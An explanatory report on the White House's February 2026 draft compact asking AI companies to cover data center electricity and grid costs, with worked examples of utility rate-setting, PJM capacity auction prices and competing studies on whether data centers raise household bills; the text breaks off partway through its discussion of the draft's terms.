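# The Trump administration's February 2026 draft compact on AI data center energy costs

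## What the draft compact was and how a data center can change household bills

The draft compact was a proposed voluntary agreement between President Donald Trump and large technology companies about the costs of the data centers that run artificial intelligence. Politico published news of it on February 9, 2026, according to a Reuters report from the same day, *US wants firms to commit to new AI data center compact* (Pitas, 2026). Politico's reporters had a copy of the draft and spoke to two unnamed administration officials for their article, *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes* (Cai, Plautz and Bikales, 2026). Under the draft, companies would promise that their data centers would not raise household electricity prices, strain water supplies or weaken the grid. They would also promise to pay for the infrastructure their data centers required. A White House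 official told Politico that the text was already out of date but did not say which parts had changed. On March 4 seven companies signed a shorter text, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge ("the Pledge"). A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), lists the signers as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

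A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility bill, and here the word mostly means households and small businesses. A technology company doesn't send their bills or set the prices on them, but it can make a promise about those bills because of how utilities recover their costs.

A data center is a building full of computer servers, storage and network equipment. About half of its electricity runs the equipment and another 40 percent runs the cooling, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). The companies that run the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers. Data centers used 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024, and a Department of Energy study cited in the report projects 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030.

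Megawatts (MW) measure how fast a customer draws electricity, and megawatt-hours (MWh) measure how much it uses over time, so a 100 MW data center running at full power for an hour uses 100 MWh. A "large load" is a customer whose demand is big enough to need its own rules, often 50 to 100 MW or more. Martin and Peskoe (2025) point out in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School paper, that the sites companies began developing in 2023 need hundreds of megawatts, as much as the city of Cleveland.

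Some developers build their own power plants beside their data centers to supply them directly, which is called behind-the-meter generation. Most prefer to buy power from the local utility, so their data centers use the same power plants and lines as everyone else.

### The parts of a household bill

A household's electricity bill covers generation, transmission and distribution, plus taxes and other costs regulators allow, such as help for low-income customers. In some regions, the generation part includes a separate charge for capacity.

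Generation is the cost of making the electricity. In much of the country, a grid operator buys electricity through auctions. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how these auctions work. The paper comes from the consultancy E3, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for it. Each power plant offers electricity at a price. The operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand, then pays every accepted plant the price of the most expensive offer it accepted. Extra demand can therefore raise the cost of all the power in the auction, including the power that households would have used anyway.

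A capacity market is an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year, whether or not they run much, and all customers help pay for it. Utilities must buy enough capacity to cover the forecast peak in demand plus a safety margin. The best-known capacity market belongs to PJM, which operates the grid and wholesale market in all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Because the auction relies on forecasts, a data center can push up the price before it starts using power.

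Transmission is the network of high-voltage lines that moves power over long distances. Distribution is the low-voltage network of poles, wires and transformers that delivers it to customers.

Generation is the largest component of the price of electricity, according to *Factors affecting electricity prices*, an explainer from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. Distribution made up 35 percent of all utility costs in 2023, according to a report cited by EUCI, an energy training company. But every significant data center connects at the higher transmission voltage and rarely affects distribution costs, according to the Regulatory Assistance Project, a group that advises energy regulators. A household's bill can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to data centers, and a promise about data center costs will not prevent those increases.

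### How a utility divides its costs

A utility starts from its revenue requirement, the total it must collect in a year to cover fuel and purchased power, wages, taxes, depreciation of its equipment and a permitted profit on its investments. Beer and colleagues describe four steps for turning this total into prices. The utility first divides the total by function: generation, transmission, distribution and customer service. It then sorts the costs within each function by whether they depend on energy use, peak demand or the number of customers. Next, it assigns the costs to customer classes, typically residential, commercial and industrial. Finally, it designs prices to recover each class's share.

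Under the guiding principle, called cost causation, each class of customer should pay roughly the costs it causes. This is why households pay more per unit than factories. A factory takes power at high voltage and needs little of the local network, while a suburb needs wires to every home, and the utility has to recover their cost over the modest amount of power each home uses. According to the EIA, the average US price in 2025 was 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour (a thousandth of a MWh) for residential customers, 13.41 cents for commercial customers and 8.62 cents for industrial ones.

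The principle is hard to apply because there is more than one reasonable way to divide shared costs. For example, a data center might use 17 percent of a utility's energy but, because it draws power evenly day and night, account for only 10 percent of demand in the peak hour. If the utility divides the cost of a $100 million transmission line by energy use, the data center owes $17 million. If it divides the cost by peak demand, the data center owes $10 million, and other customers pay the $7 million difference. If the data center switches to its own generators for that one peak hour, its share under the second method could fall to almost nothing, even though it uses the line for the rest of the year.

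Martin and Peskoe emphasize this looseness. Classes of customers fight over the division of costs in a rate case, the formal proceeding in which a state commission approves a utility's prices. The utility supplies most of the evidence, industrial customers can afford lawyers and analysts, and courts seldom overturn the result. Beer and colleagues see the same proceedings as a safeguard, because they involve thousands of pages of testimony and include consumer advocates. Both descriptions can be true, since a proceeding can have broad participation and still lack a neutral formula for dividing the costs.

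### Who sets the prices

The Federal Power Act of 1935 set the main division of authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026), the act limited federal authority to transmission between states and wholesale sales, meaning sales for resale. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates both. States control nearly everything else, including retail prices and which power plants to build and where.

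State public utility commissions set the retail rates of investor-owned utilities, which are private companies. These utilities serve about three-quarters of Americans, according to *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, a blog post from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. Local governments generally oversee city-owned utilities, and members or their elected boards oversee rural cooperatives. Most of Texas has its own grid, which exchanges no power with neighboring states, so FERC has no authority over rates there.

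A data center's size does not remove it from state oversight. Steel mills and refineries have long counted as retail customers, which states oversee, because they use the power themselves, the law firm Pillsbury notes, and data centers have been treated the same way.

FERC sets wholesale transmission rates, which generally pass straight through into retail rates. A household's exposure to wholesale market prices depends on its state. In some states, the utility still owns its power plants, and customers carry most of the risk of a bad investment because approved costs flow into their rates. In others, the utility buys power from competing plant owners, who carry more of that risk, but households are more exposed to swings in the market price.

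The White House doesn't set retail or wholesale electricity prices. Cai and colleagues noted in their first report on the draft compact that grid operators, state regulators and utilities would have to write rules or contracts before parts of the compact could take effect. One common tool is a large-load tariff, a separate set of prices and contract terms that a state regulator approves for very large customers.

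### A worked example

If a utility must recover $1 billion a year and sells 10 million MWh, its average price is $100 per MWh. If a new data center then buys 2 million MWh a year, about what a site drawing 230 MW around the clock would use, the utility's sales rise to 12 million MWh.

If serving the data center adds $150 million a year to the utility's costs, the average price becomes $1,150 million divided by 12 million MWh, or about $96 per MWh. If it adds $300 million, the average becomes about $108. The annual bill for a household that uses 10 MWh a year and pays the average price would go from $1,000 to about $958 in the first case and $1,083 in the second. The average price would stay at $100 if the data center added $200 million, which is $100 for each of the 2 million MWh it uses. In general, a new customer raises or lowers the average price depending on whether serving it costs more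 or less per MWh than the old average.

Which case applies depends largely on how much spare capacity the utility has at peak demand. Planners size the grid for a few extreme hours, typically the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. A data center that fits into that capacity brings in revenue at little extra cost. One that forces the utility to build a new power plant and new lines at today's prices can easily cost more to serve than the old average. Curtailment, which means cutting a customer's power use when the grid is short of power, can lower the cost of serving a data center because the utility no longer has to build for that customer's demand in the worst hours.

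So far everyone has paid the same average price. Suppose instead that the data center's owner pays the whole added cost itself.

| Added cost per year | Average price if everyone shares | Price for other customers if the owner pays the added cost | Owner's own price in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $96 | $100 | $75 |
| $200 million | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| $300 million | $108 | $100 | $150 |

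When the owner pays only its added cost, other customers pay $100 in both cases. This protects them in the expensive case. Under the shared price, the owner would have paid about $217 million of the $300 million it caused, and everybody else would have paid the remaining $83 million. Recovering from other customers a cost that one customer caused is called cost shifting. In the cheap case, though, other customers pay more than they would have under the shared price. Under that price, the owner would have paid about $192 million, some $42 million more than it caused, and the surplus would have lowered everyone else's price to $96.

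For other customers' bills to fall, the owner has to pay the cost it adds plus part of the cost of the existing system. In the cheap case, an extra $50 million a year from the owner would lower the price for others to $95. Regulators call the cost of the existing system "embedded" and the cost of expanding it "incremental". An article in Utility Dive, a trade publication, argues that these are separate costs and that a data center should pay both. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has companies "paying the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, no matter what". On its own, that phrase could mean the incremental cost alone or the incremental cost plus a share of the embedded cost. Households would avoid an increase under the first reading and get a reduction under the second.

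### Three routes to a household bill

The example assumes that someone can identify the added cost and bill the owner for it. In practice, costs reach households by three routes, and billing the owner works much better for some than for others.

Shared grid spending is the most direct way a data center can raise household bills. Connecting a power plant or a large customer to the grid, a process called interconnection, involves an engineering study, approval and construction. A utility can bill the data center for the line to the nearest substation, since no other customer uses it. But a large new demand may also require a network upgrade, which is work on the shared transmission grid. Other customers will use the upgraded grid too, so utilities have often spread the cost across all of them. Customers in seven PJM states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers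 from 2022 to 2024, according to the Kleinman Center. Martin and Peskoe partly blame the split in authority between FERC and the state commissions, whose separate methods for dividing transmission costs can leave other customers paying for data centers. Beer and colleagues accept that the risk is real but think such worries may be overstated, because regulators can charge network upgrades to the customer that triggers them. The disagreement is mostly about whether regulators do so.

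Higher wholesale prices are harder to deal with. If the invented utility bought its power at auction and the data center's demand raised the price by $5 per MWh, the owner would pay the new price for its own 2 million MWh. The other customers would also pay $5 more for each of their 10 million MWh, or $50 million a year in total, and none of that would appear as a cost of serving the data center.

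Something similar has happened around Chicago, in PJM's territory. On June 1, 2025, the price of default generation supply for households there rose by 3 cents to about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Regulatory Assistance Project estimates that this adds roughly $100 to $200 a year to most customers' bills. The local utility attributed the rise mainly to PJM's capacity auction, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed a significant part of the increases in that market to existing and forecast data centers. The Regulatory Assistance Project warns against blaming data centers alone, because slow permits, long waits to connect new power plants and hurried changes to the auction rules had also kept supply tight.

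Beer and colleagues distinguish rising rates from cost shifting, because everyone's price can go up even when each customer pays its proper share. This distinction is correct as accounting and may matter in a rate case, but households pay the higher price either way. A company could therefore pay every bill a utility sent it and still break a promise not to raise household prices. The surest remedy for this kind of increase is more supply or less peak demand, provided it arrives in time.

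A failed project can also leave equipment unpaid for, because utilities build ahead of demand that may not come. According to the Regulatory Assistance Project, this happened in much of the country in the 1980s, when forecasts of major growth proved wrong. Current forecasts are shaky too. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only about 50 to 60 percent of the data center capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to come online on time. Developers may also ask several utilities for power for the same project, which inflates forecast demand.

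In the cheap case, the data center adds $150 million a year in costs. Assume that $100 million of this pays for lines and plant and the rest pays for fuel. If the utility builds the lines and plant but the data center never opens, the utility saves the fuel cost but still has to recover $1,100 million a year from the original 10 million MWh. The price rises to $110 per MWh, so everyone's bill goes up by 10 percent instead of falling by 4 percent.

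The usual defense is a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for reserved power or equipment even if it goes unused. Many utilities ask for slightly less, a minimum payment on perhaps 70 to 90 percent of the contracted capacity. If the owner in the example kept paying 80 percent of the $100 million, other customers would have to cover $20 million, and their price would rise to $102 rather than $110. This protection depends on the company's ability to pay. A hyperscaler can probably keep paying for a building it has abandoned, but a small developer with one project and no tenant may not be able to, so utilities also ask for deposits, collateral and exit fees before they start to build.

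## Rising bills, their disputed cause and the first promises to pay, 2025 to January 2026

Electricity prices for American households rose faster than prices in general in 2025. The average residential price rose from 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to 17.2 cents in 2025, according to the November 2026 edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). (The agency's explainer gives 17.30 cents for 2025.) At these prices, a household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $70, or 4 percent, more in 2025 than in 2024.

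By the end of the year prices were climbing faster than that. In November 2025 the residential price was 5.5 percent higher than a year before, Utility Dive reported from EIA data, and commercial, industrial and transportation customers all had larger increases. The electricity component of the consumer price index rose 6.7 percent over the 12 months to December, according to FreightWaves' *Consumer Price Index reports continued hikes in 2025*, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) put overall inflation at 2.7 percent. In the 12 months to January 2026 electricity rose 6.3 percent and consumer prices as a whole 2.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *12-month percentage change, Consumer Price Index, selected categories, January 2026* (2026).

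Natural gas explains part of this. Its average spot price rose 56 percent in 2025, after an inflation-adjusted record low in 2024. Gas-fired plants often set the price in wholesale power auctions, and the EIA's *U.S. wholesale day-ahead electricity prices rose in 2025* (2026) attributes higher prices at most major trading hubs largely to the cost of gas. Prices rose most in New England, by $29 per MWh, and fell by $14 per MWh at a hub in the upper Northwest.

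Nationally, the average electricity price across all types of customer was only 3 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019 after inflation, and 6 percent lower than in 2010, according to slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group's *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*. People who blamed data centers and people who defended them could both cite accurate price figures in early 2026 because they were looking at different years and places.

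### Falling prices in states where demand grew

The best statistical evidence for the defense came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared price changes in the 48 contiguous states. The consultancy Brattle (2025) contributed to a wider Berkeley Lab report on the same subject that added case studies of individual states.

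Between 2019 and 2024 the average US electricity price rose 23 percent, roughly in line with inflation. Adjusted for inflation, prices fell in 31 states and rose in 17. In California they rose by 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the increase in any other state.

To separate the causes, Wiser and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors goes with an outcome when the others are held fixed. Their equation has the form

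Δp = α + Xβ + γΔp₀ + ε

Here Δp is a state's price change over five years, and Δp₀ is its price change over the preceding five years. X is a set of seven other factors: growth in electricity sales, growth in rooftop solar, growth in large wind and solar plants, state requirements to buy renewable power, exposure to gas prices, major power outages, and a marker for California. The regression estimates α, β and γ, and ε is the unexplained remainder. For 2019 to 2024, the equation explains most of the variation between states (an adjusted R² of 0.86), though the California marker accounts for much of that.

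On average, a state whose electricity sales grew by 10 percent had a price 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower than it would otherwise have had (standard error 0.1 cents). This is probably because much of the recent growth in utility spending went on replacing old lines and poles, which was needed anyway, and a growing state could spread that cost over more sales, as in the lower-price case in the worked example above. Cai and colleagues reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the same argument by pointing to two states. In one of them, North Dakota, demand had grown by roughly 35 percent in five years, but the price had not risen, even before adjusting for inflation.

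However, the 0.6 cents applies to the average price across all customers. When Wiser and colleagues looked at residential prices alone, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They note that commercial customers led the growth in demand and that the division of costs has tended to favor large customers. The study therefore offers little support for a promise that data centers will lower household bills, though it is often quoted to support that claim.

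It also measures total demand, of which data centers were only a part. Prices may also partly drive demand, because developers look for cheap power when they choose a site. Wiser and colleagues consider this a small problem over five years, since customers don't change their use much when prices change. But the studies they cite cover how much electricity customers use, and a company choosing which state to build in could be far more sensitive to price. The data stop at the end of 2024. A 2026 update left the main findings largely unchanged, according to Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026).

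*Retail rate trends in the US* (DeCourcey and Saraswat, 2026), published on February 2, 2026, a week before news of the draft compact, had a similar message. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, commissioned the study from the consulting firm Charles River Associates. The institute's members earn a return on the lines and plants they build for new customers, so they have a financial interest in the study's findings.

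Charles River Associates compared residential electricity prices by state over the five years to October 2025. In 34 states, prices had changed by less than the national average. The largest increases were in California and the Northeast, where the firm examined utilities' annual FERC filings to find which costs had grown. At one northeastern utility, total costs rose from 18.5 to 22.6 cents per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, and purchased power accounted for more than half of the increase. California's three largest utilities spent more than $40 billion on wildfire prevention and insurance over roughly the same period. Companies are building few major data centers in either region, so the firm considers it highly unlikely that data centers caused the increases there.

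This is a good argument about the places where prices rose most over five years. It is less informative about the places where the data centers are, because the consultants, DeCourcey and Saraswat, did not try to estimate what prices there would have been without them. They also wrote that data centers did not trigger price increases, except in PJM. The Edison Electric Institute's *New Analysis Finds U.S. Electricity Rates Have Remained Stable* (2026) leaves that exception out of its headline, and a subheading reads that data centers "Are Not Driving Increases in Electricity Costs".

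### The exception in the mid-Atlantic

PJM capacity prices are in dollars per megawatt per day. The table's prices for the main auctions come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a document on the New Jersey state government's website. The last column shows what a hypothetical household that accounts for 2 kilowatts of the region's peak demand would pay for capacity at each price, if its supplier bought all its capacity at auction and passed on the cost.

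| Year, starting June 1 | Price per megawatt-day | Household's cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $21 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $197 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $240 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $243 |

The June 2025 price jump caused the higher bills around Chicago. When Politico reported on the draft in February 2026, the auctions had already set the two later prices, but customers were not yet paying them.

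PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated how much of the cost came from data centers by calculating what an auction would have cost if the demand forecast had not included them. The monitor published its results for the December 2025 auction on January 5, 2026, according to Maize's *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge*. Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion total, or 40 percent, Utility Dive reported. That means they raised the cost of the auction by about two-thirds. PJM's territory has about 67 million people, so $6.5 billion is close to $100 per person for the year, although businesses pay a large part of it.

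About $6.2 billion of that $6.5 billion was for data centers that had not yet been built but could open by the delivery year starting in June 2027. Over the last three auctions, forecast data centers, beyond those already running, accounted for $21.3 billion of the $47.2 billion total.

An earlier agreement between PJM and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had put a ceiling and a floor on the price for two auctions. Without it, the monitor estimated, the December auction would have cost $9.9 billion more, or about $26 billion in all. The ceiling saved customers $13.1 billion over the two auctions. Even with prices this high, the auction did not attract enough power plants to meet the region's reliability requirement. PJM (2025) announced that the shortfall was about 6,500 MW and that this was the first auction in which the whole region had fallen short. The year before, the region had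 exceeded the requirement by only 139 MW.

One reason to be careful with the monitor's percentages is that they depend on an uncertain demand forecast. PJM had based the forecast on year-old figures, and Stu Bresler, a PJM executive, said in December that the next one could be significantly lower, partly because of stricter checks on proposed projects. The monitor wrote of "extreme uncertainty" about how many data centers would be added. If many never open, customers will have paid a high price to prepare for demand that did not appear, though the monitor's figure for what the forecast cost them would still be right.

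The other question is what it means to say that data centers caused 40 percent of a price. Charles River Associates points out that long waits for grid connections and higher construction costs had also delayed new plants in PJM. When supply is this tight, slightly less demand or slightly more supply would lower the price a lot. An analyst can remove the data centers from the calculation and find that they explain 40 percent of the cost, then remove the delays to new plants instead and perhaps find that these explain as much or more. Such percentages don't have to add up to 100, so slow construction could have played a large role even if the monitor's number is right. The monitor, however, calls data center growth the "primary reason" for conditions in the market.

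### Why the national average doesn't show it

Data centers could therefore make a PJM household's bill much higher while every national figure looked ordinary. The simplest of several reasons is that a national average dilutes regional increases. PJM's 67 million people are about a fifth of the US population, and many of them are shielded from the auction price. If prices rose 20 percent for a tenth of the country's households and 2 percent for everyone else, the national average would rise 3.8 percent, which could also result from a modest increase everywhere.

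The shielded households are mostly those whose utility owns its power plants. Such a utility pays the high capacity price to cover its customers' demand, but its own plants receive the same price, so the two largely cancel out. According to Charles River Associates, customers of Dominion Energy, which owns power plants, noticed only a minor effect when the capacity price in its part of PJM rose 798 percent. Customers in Pennsylvania and Maryland had the largest rate increases in the country between 2024 and 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

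Dominion is the main utility in Virginia, which has the world's greatest concentration of data centers. The auction can shift much of the cost of Virginia's growth to people in other states, which can distort any study that compares each state's prices with its own demand. If demand grows in Virginia but the resulting price increase occurs in Maryland, where demand has grown little, both states would appear to show that growing demand keeps prices down.

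The regression by Wiser and colleagues ends in 2024, before the first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. Their conclusion does cite the mid-Atlantic auctions as proof that a spike in demand can bring large price increases in the near term, and it refers to a news report of 20 percent increases for residential customers in New Jersey. The five-year comparison from Charles River Associates runs to October 2025, but the firm acknowledges that the comparison doesn't fully capture the effect of the auctions either.

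The studies conflict less than the headlines about them suggest. Before 2025, growing demand usually coincided with lower average electricity prices, and in early 2026 there was still no sign in most of the country that this pattern had reversed. But in the parts of PJM that buy capacity at auction, data centers had raised household bills, and further increases were on the way. How long these increases last will depend on whether developers can build new power plants at a reasonable cost, which can't be determined from past prices.

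### Prices near data centers

In the fall of 2025, Bloomberg News published a much more local analysis, comparing wholesale prices at tens of thousands of locations on the grid with those of five years earlier. Prices had risen by as much as 267 percent in some areas near data centers, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). Grid Status, a company that tracks power markets, supplied the price data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring*. Futurism reported that people within 50 miles of data centers were most affected by the increases.

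Measuring so many locations reveals local price differences that a statewide average hides. Power lines can carry only so much electricity, so when a lot of demand gathers in one place, the operator may have to run expensive plants nearby, which raises the price there above the price elsewhere.

The 267 percent figure is the largest increase, not a typical one, and it applies to wholesale power, which makes up only part of a household's bill. If a wholesale price of $20 per MWh rose by 267 percent, it would reach about $73. That would add 5.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 31 percent, to a retail price of 17 cents. Many households wouldn't pay the full increase immediately, because their utility owns power plants or has bought power in advance. The increase is also measured from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, which makes the comparison awkward. Wiser and colleagues started from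 2019 partly to avoid such complications.

A price increase near data centers doesn't prove that they caused it, either. Gas prices rose across whole regions over those five years, and some areas with many data centers may have had crowded power lines for other reasons. The Bloomberg findings are good evidence that wholesale prices rose sharply in some places where data centers cluster, but they don't show how much of a household's bill is due to data centers.

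### Costs inside utility contracts

Martin and Peskoe's March 2025 Harvard paper examines a problem that no price data would show. They took a legal approach, without regressions, and read the records of nearly 50 state proceedings on data center rates to see whether regulators could know that other customers were not paying data centers' costs.

Forty of these proceedings concerned special contracts, in which a utility and one large customer negotiate their own price. If that price is lower than the cost of serving the customer, the utility can try to recover the shortfall from everyone else in its next rate case. A commission is supposed to prevent this, but Martin and Peskoe found that commissions frequently approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis and often let the utility keep the terms secret. Few other parties took part, because contesting a contract is expensive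 and its effect on any one household is small and indirect. In Mississippi, a recent law took away regulators' authority to review contracts between a utility and a data center.

Their most striking example of a utility shifting costs on purpose comes from an antitrust lawsuit and does not involve data centers. Internal Duke Energy documents showed that the company had offered a large customer a $325 million discount to keep it from leaving for a competitor, and had planned to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. A utility can therefore have the motive and the means to shift costs, but it is harder to establish whether utilities have done so for technology companies because the contracts are confidential.

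The evidence on transmission lines is more direct. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing the retirement of old power plants and "unprecedented data center load growth", mainly in Virginia. PJM divides half the cost of such projects among utilities by their share of regional demand, and the rest by a computer model's estimate of how much each utility benefits. Virginia's utilities received about half of the bill and Maryland's about 10 percent.

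State rules then determine which customers pay. Maryland's three investor-owned utilities put an average of 66 percent of their transmission costs on residential customers. Maryland's 10 percent share of the $5 billion is $500 million, so its households would owe about $330 million, spread over many years, for lines that PJM planned largely because of data centers in another state. The lines will also make those households' own supply more reliable, which is PJM's reason for sharing the cost. Martin and Peskoe accept that there is some benefit, but they object that PJM designed the method for lines that serve the public at large, not for lines meant mainly to supply a few very large customers.

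In a smaller case, Virginia's largest utility applied in 2024 to build a $23 million project for one new data center. The commission's staff concluded that the project probably would not be needed at the time without the data center. Under the existing rules, residential customers would still pay about half of the cost.

Martin and Peskoe do not estimate how much money moves from households to data centers nationally, and nobody could do so from the public record. They admit that the transfer could in theory go the other way, with a utility overcharging a rich customer to lower everyone else's rates, but they doubt that such an offer would attract many data centers. The utilities respond, in a study by Charles River Associates, that newer tariffs require large customers to pay for upgrades, sign long contracts and put up collateral. Charles River Associates lists these protections but doesn't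 check whether the customers' payments have covered their costs. The two sides were arguing about the quality of regulation, and neither had the figures to settle the question.

### Promises in January 2026

By January 2026, the Trump administration strongly supported rapid data center construction, but electricity bills could hurt it in the midterm elections. It asked the companies to pay before research had settled why bills were rising.

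That month, Microsoft announced that it would pay more for its data centers' electricity, cover any additional infrastructure and reduce its water consumption, according to Cai and colleagues. It also said it would no longer accept local tax breaks. President Trump praised the announcement on Truth Social and wrote that he was working with other technology companies too, so that Americans would not "pick up the tab" for the companies' power. A White House spokesperson repeated the phrase in February in response to Politico's questions about the draft.

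Microsoft's promise to refuse tax breaks went further than protecting ratepayers. If a county waives a data center's property tax, it has less money for schools and roads or has to collect more from other taxpayers, even if the utility's rates are fair. Microsoft could keep this promise without anyone's permission, whereas it could pay higher electricity rates only if regulators approved them.

Other companies said they already covered their own costs. Meta said it paid for all the energy it used, and a study it commissioned in 2025 concluded that the clean energy projects it supported did not raise costs for ratepayers. Wright described a Google deal in Georgia as freezing electricity prices for three years and predicted more such announcements.

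The administration also turned to PJM, the one region with strong evidence that data centers had raised bills. In January the governors of the PJM states signed an agreement with the secretaries of energy and the interior. According to Charles River Associates, the agreement aimed to extend the cap on the capacity prices that retail customers pay, support the construction of new power plants for data centers, and make sure that data centers paid for that capacity.

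The cap limits what everyone pays, including the data centers, since all customers in a PJM zone pay the same capacity price. It brings quick relief but adds no supply, and a lower price may make investors less willing to build, which is presumably why the agreement combined the cap with support for new plants. The payment terms were a larger change. PJM's capacity market has no way to charge the cost of new demand to the customers responsible for it, and the governors and secretaries wanted one.

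The signatories could not create it by signing a document, because PJM runs the auctions under rules that FERC has to approve, and Charles River Associates lists neither as a signatory. Cai and colleagues describe the White House's part in January as an "unprecedented appeal" to PJM.

The market monitor had recommended a stricter approach in an earlier report on PJM's auctions, which the American Public Power Association summarized. It proposed requiring new data centers to bring their own new generation. The monitor argued that this would limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, although the effect of data centers already on the grid would remain.

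Several of these ideas returned in the draft compact a few weeks later, as the terms that Politico reported make clear.

| Idea | Source by January 2026 | In the reported draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers pay for the new power plants they need | January PJM agreement | Yes, 100 percent of the cost, with no limit to one region |
| Companies pay for added grid infrastructure | Microsoft | Yes, for the transmission upgrades needed to connect |
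| Companies reduce their effect on water | Microsoft | Yes, as a promise to be "water positive" |
| A cap on capacity prices | January PJM agreement | Not among the reported terms |
| No local tax breaks | Microsoft | No |

The draft followed the monitor's proposal only partway. A data center that brings its own generation adds supply along with its demand, so the auction price need not rise if the plant opens on time. A company that promises only to pay for new generation could keep its word and still see the plant open years after its data center. Until then, other customers would go on paying the higher auction price.

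## The draft of February 2026: who would pay for power plants and power lines

No full copy of the draft compact appears to be public, so outsiders know its wording only through Politico's report. Cai and colleagues reported that the administration hoped to unveil the agreement at a showy White House event. The draft addressed large technology companies and data center developers, and the reporters wrote that it could cover OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, among others. None of the five immediately commented, and it was unclear which companies the White House had invited or which had agreed to sign.

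The White House disputed the draft's text but did not dispute the plan itself. One official called the draft "outdated and no longer accurate", but a spokesperson, Taylor Rogers, said on the record that technology companies were working with the president and promised more news soon. Two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks Vows From Tech Firms to Cover Data Center Costs* (2026) described officials pressing executives to sign "non-binding compacts" on the cost of power and infrastructure. That supports Politico's account of the effort but does not verify the draft's wording. Other descriptions of the draft rely on Politico, including Semafor's *White House reportedly seeks data center pact with tech companies* (2026) and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Federal and State Policymakers Target AI Data Centers* (2026).

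Cai and colleagues quote only a few phrases from the draft and paraphrase the rest, so it's possible to read too much into single words. For example, the word "required" matters a great deal in the promise about transmission, but it may be the reporters' word rather than the draft's.

Five clauses in the draft concerned who would pay for electricity. They covered new power plants, long-term contracts, transmission upgrades, retail rates and leased data centers. The draft also had clauses on emergencies, water and neighbors.

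### New power plants

Under the draft's central provision, developers of AI data centers would pay the full cost of the new power generation needed to serve their facilities.

The draft's approach would work best in states where the utility owns its power plants. If such a utility builds a $1 billion gas plant for a data center, it normally recovers the cost through its rates, and every class of customer pays a share. Under the draft, the technology company would pay all of it. Where utilities buy power in a market, households pay the market price, and new demand can raise that price long before a new plant is finished.

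Suppose that the capacity price is $200 per megawatt-day, and that a 1,000 MW data center adds its demand to the auction before any new plant is ready. The price rises to $300. The data center pays its own capacity bill in full, about $110 million a year, and its owner has also agreed to pay the whole cost of a new plant. But the region's other customers use 10,000 MW, and they now pay the extra $100 too:

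10,000 MW × $100 per MW-day × 365 days = $365 million a year

That money goes to the owners of existing power plants. Because it isn't a charge for new generation, the company has kept its promise. If the plant opens three years after the data center, the other customers will have paid nearly $1.1 billion extra, and the clause as reported has no provision for refunding them.

A $100 increase is plausible. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (Liu and Mays, 2026) reproduces the demand curve that PJM used for the year starting in June 2025. On the steepest part of the curve, losing about 3,600 MW of supply, or 2 percent of what the region needed, raises the price by roughly $100. Utility Dive reported that the market monitor estimated existing and forecast data centers added $10.48 per MWh, or 9 percent, to the wholesale cost of power in PJM in the first seven months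 of 2026. Utility Dive noted that the estimate covers only the capacity market, not any effect on energy and transmission costs.

In real markets, two things can make the $365 million smaller. First, some customers' suppliers own power plants or have bought capacity in advance, and PJM (2026) points out that these customers are not exposed to the auction price. If they accounted for 4,000 of the 10,000 MW, the extra cost would fall to $219 million. Second, a price cap can limit the auction price. PJM's July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, ended at the cap of $325. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, according to a PJM simulation described in Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

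Once the price reaches the cap, another data center can't raise it. Instead, the region ends up with less capacity than it needs, in this case by 6,831 MW. PJM's reserve for that year is 14.7 percent, against a target of 20.6 percent. PJM stresses that such a shortfall doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, but it does mean more risk. So a cap protects household bills partly by making everyone's supply less secure, and a company's promise to pay for generation doesn't fix that until the generation exists.

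### Late plants and plants that add nothing

Even a company that can pay for a power plant can't get one quickly. Large transformers alone take three to five years to arrive, according to Liu and Mays. The July auction attracted only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades to old ones, down from 2,668 MW two auctions earlier. Meanwhile, PJM's forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 MW in one year.

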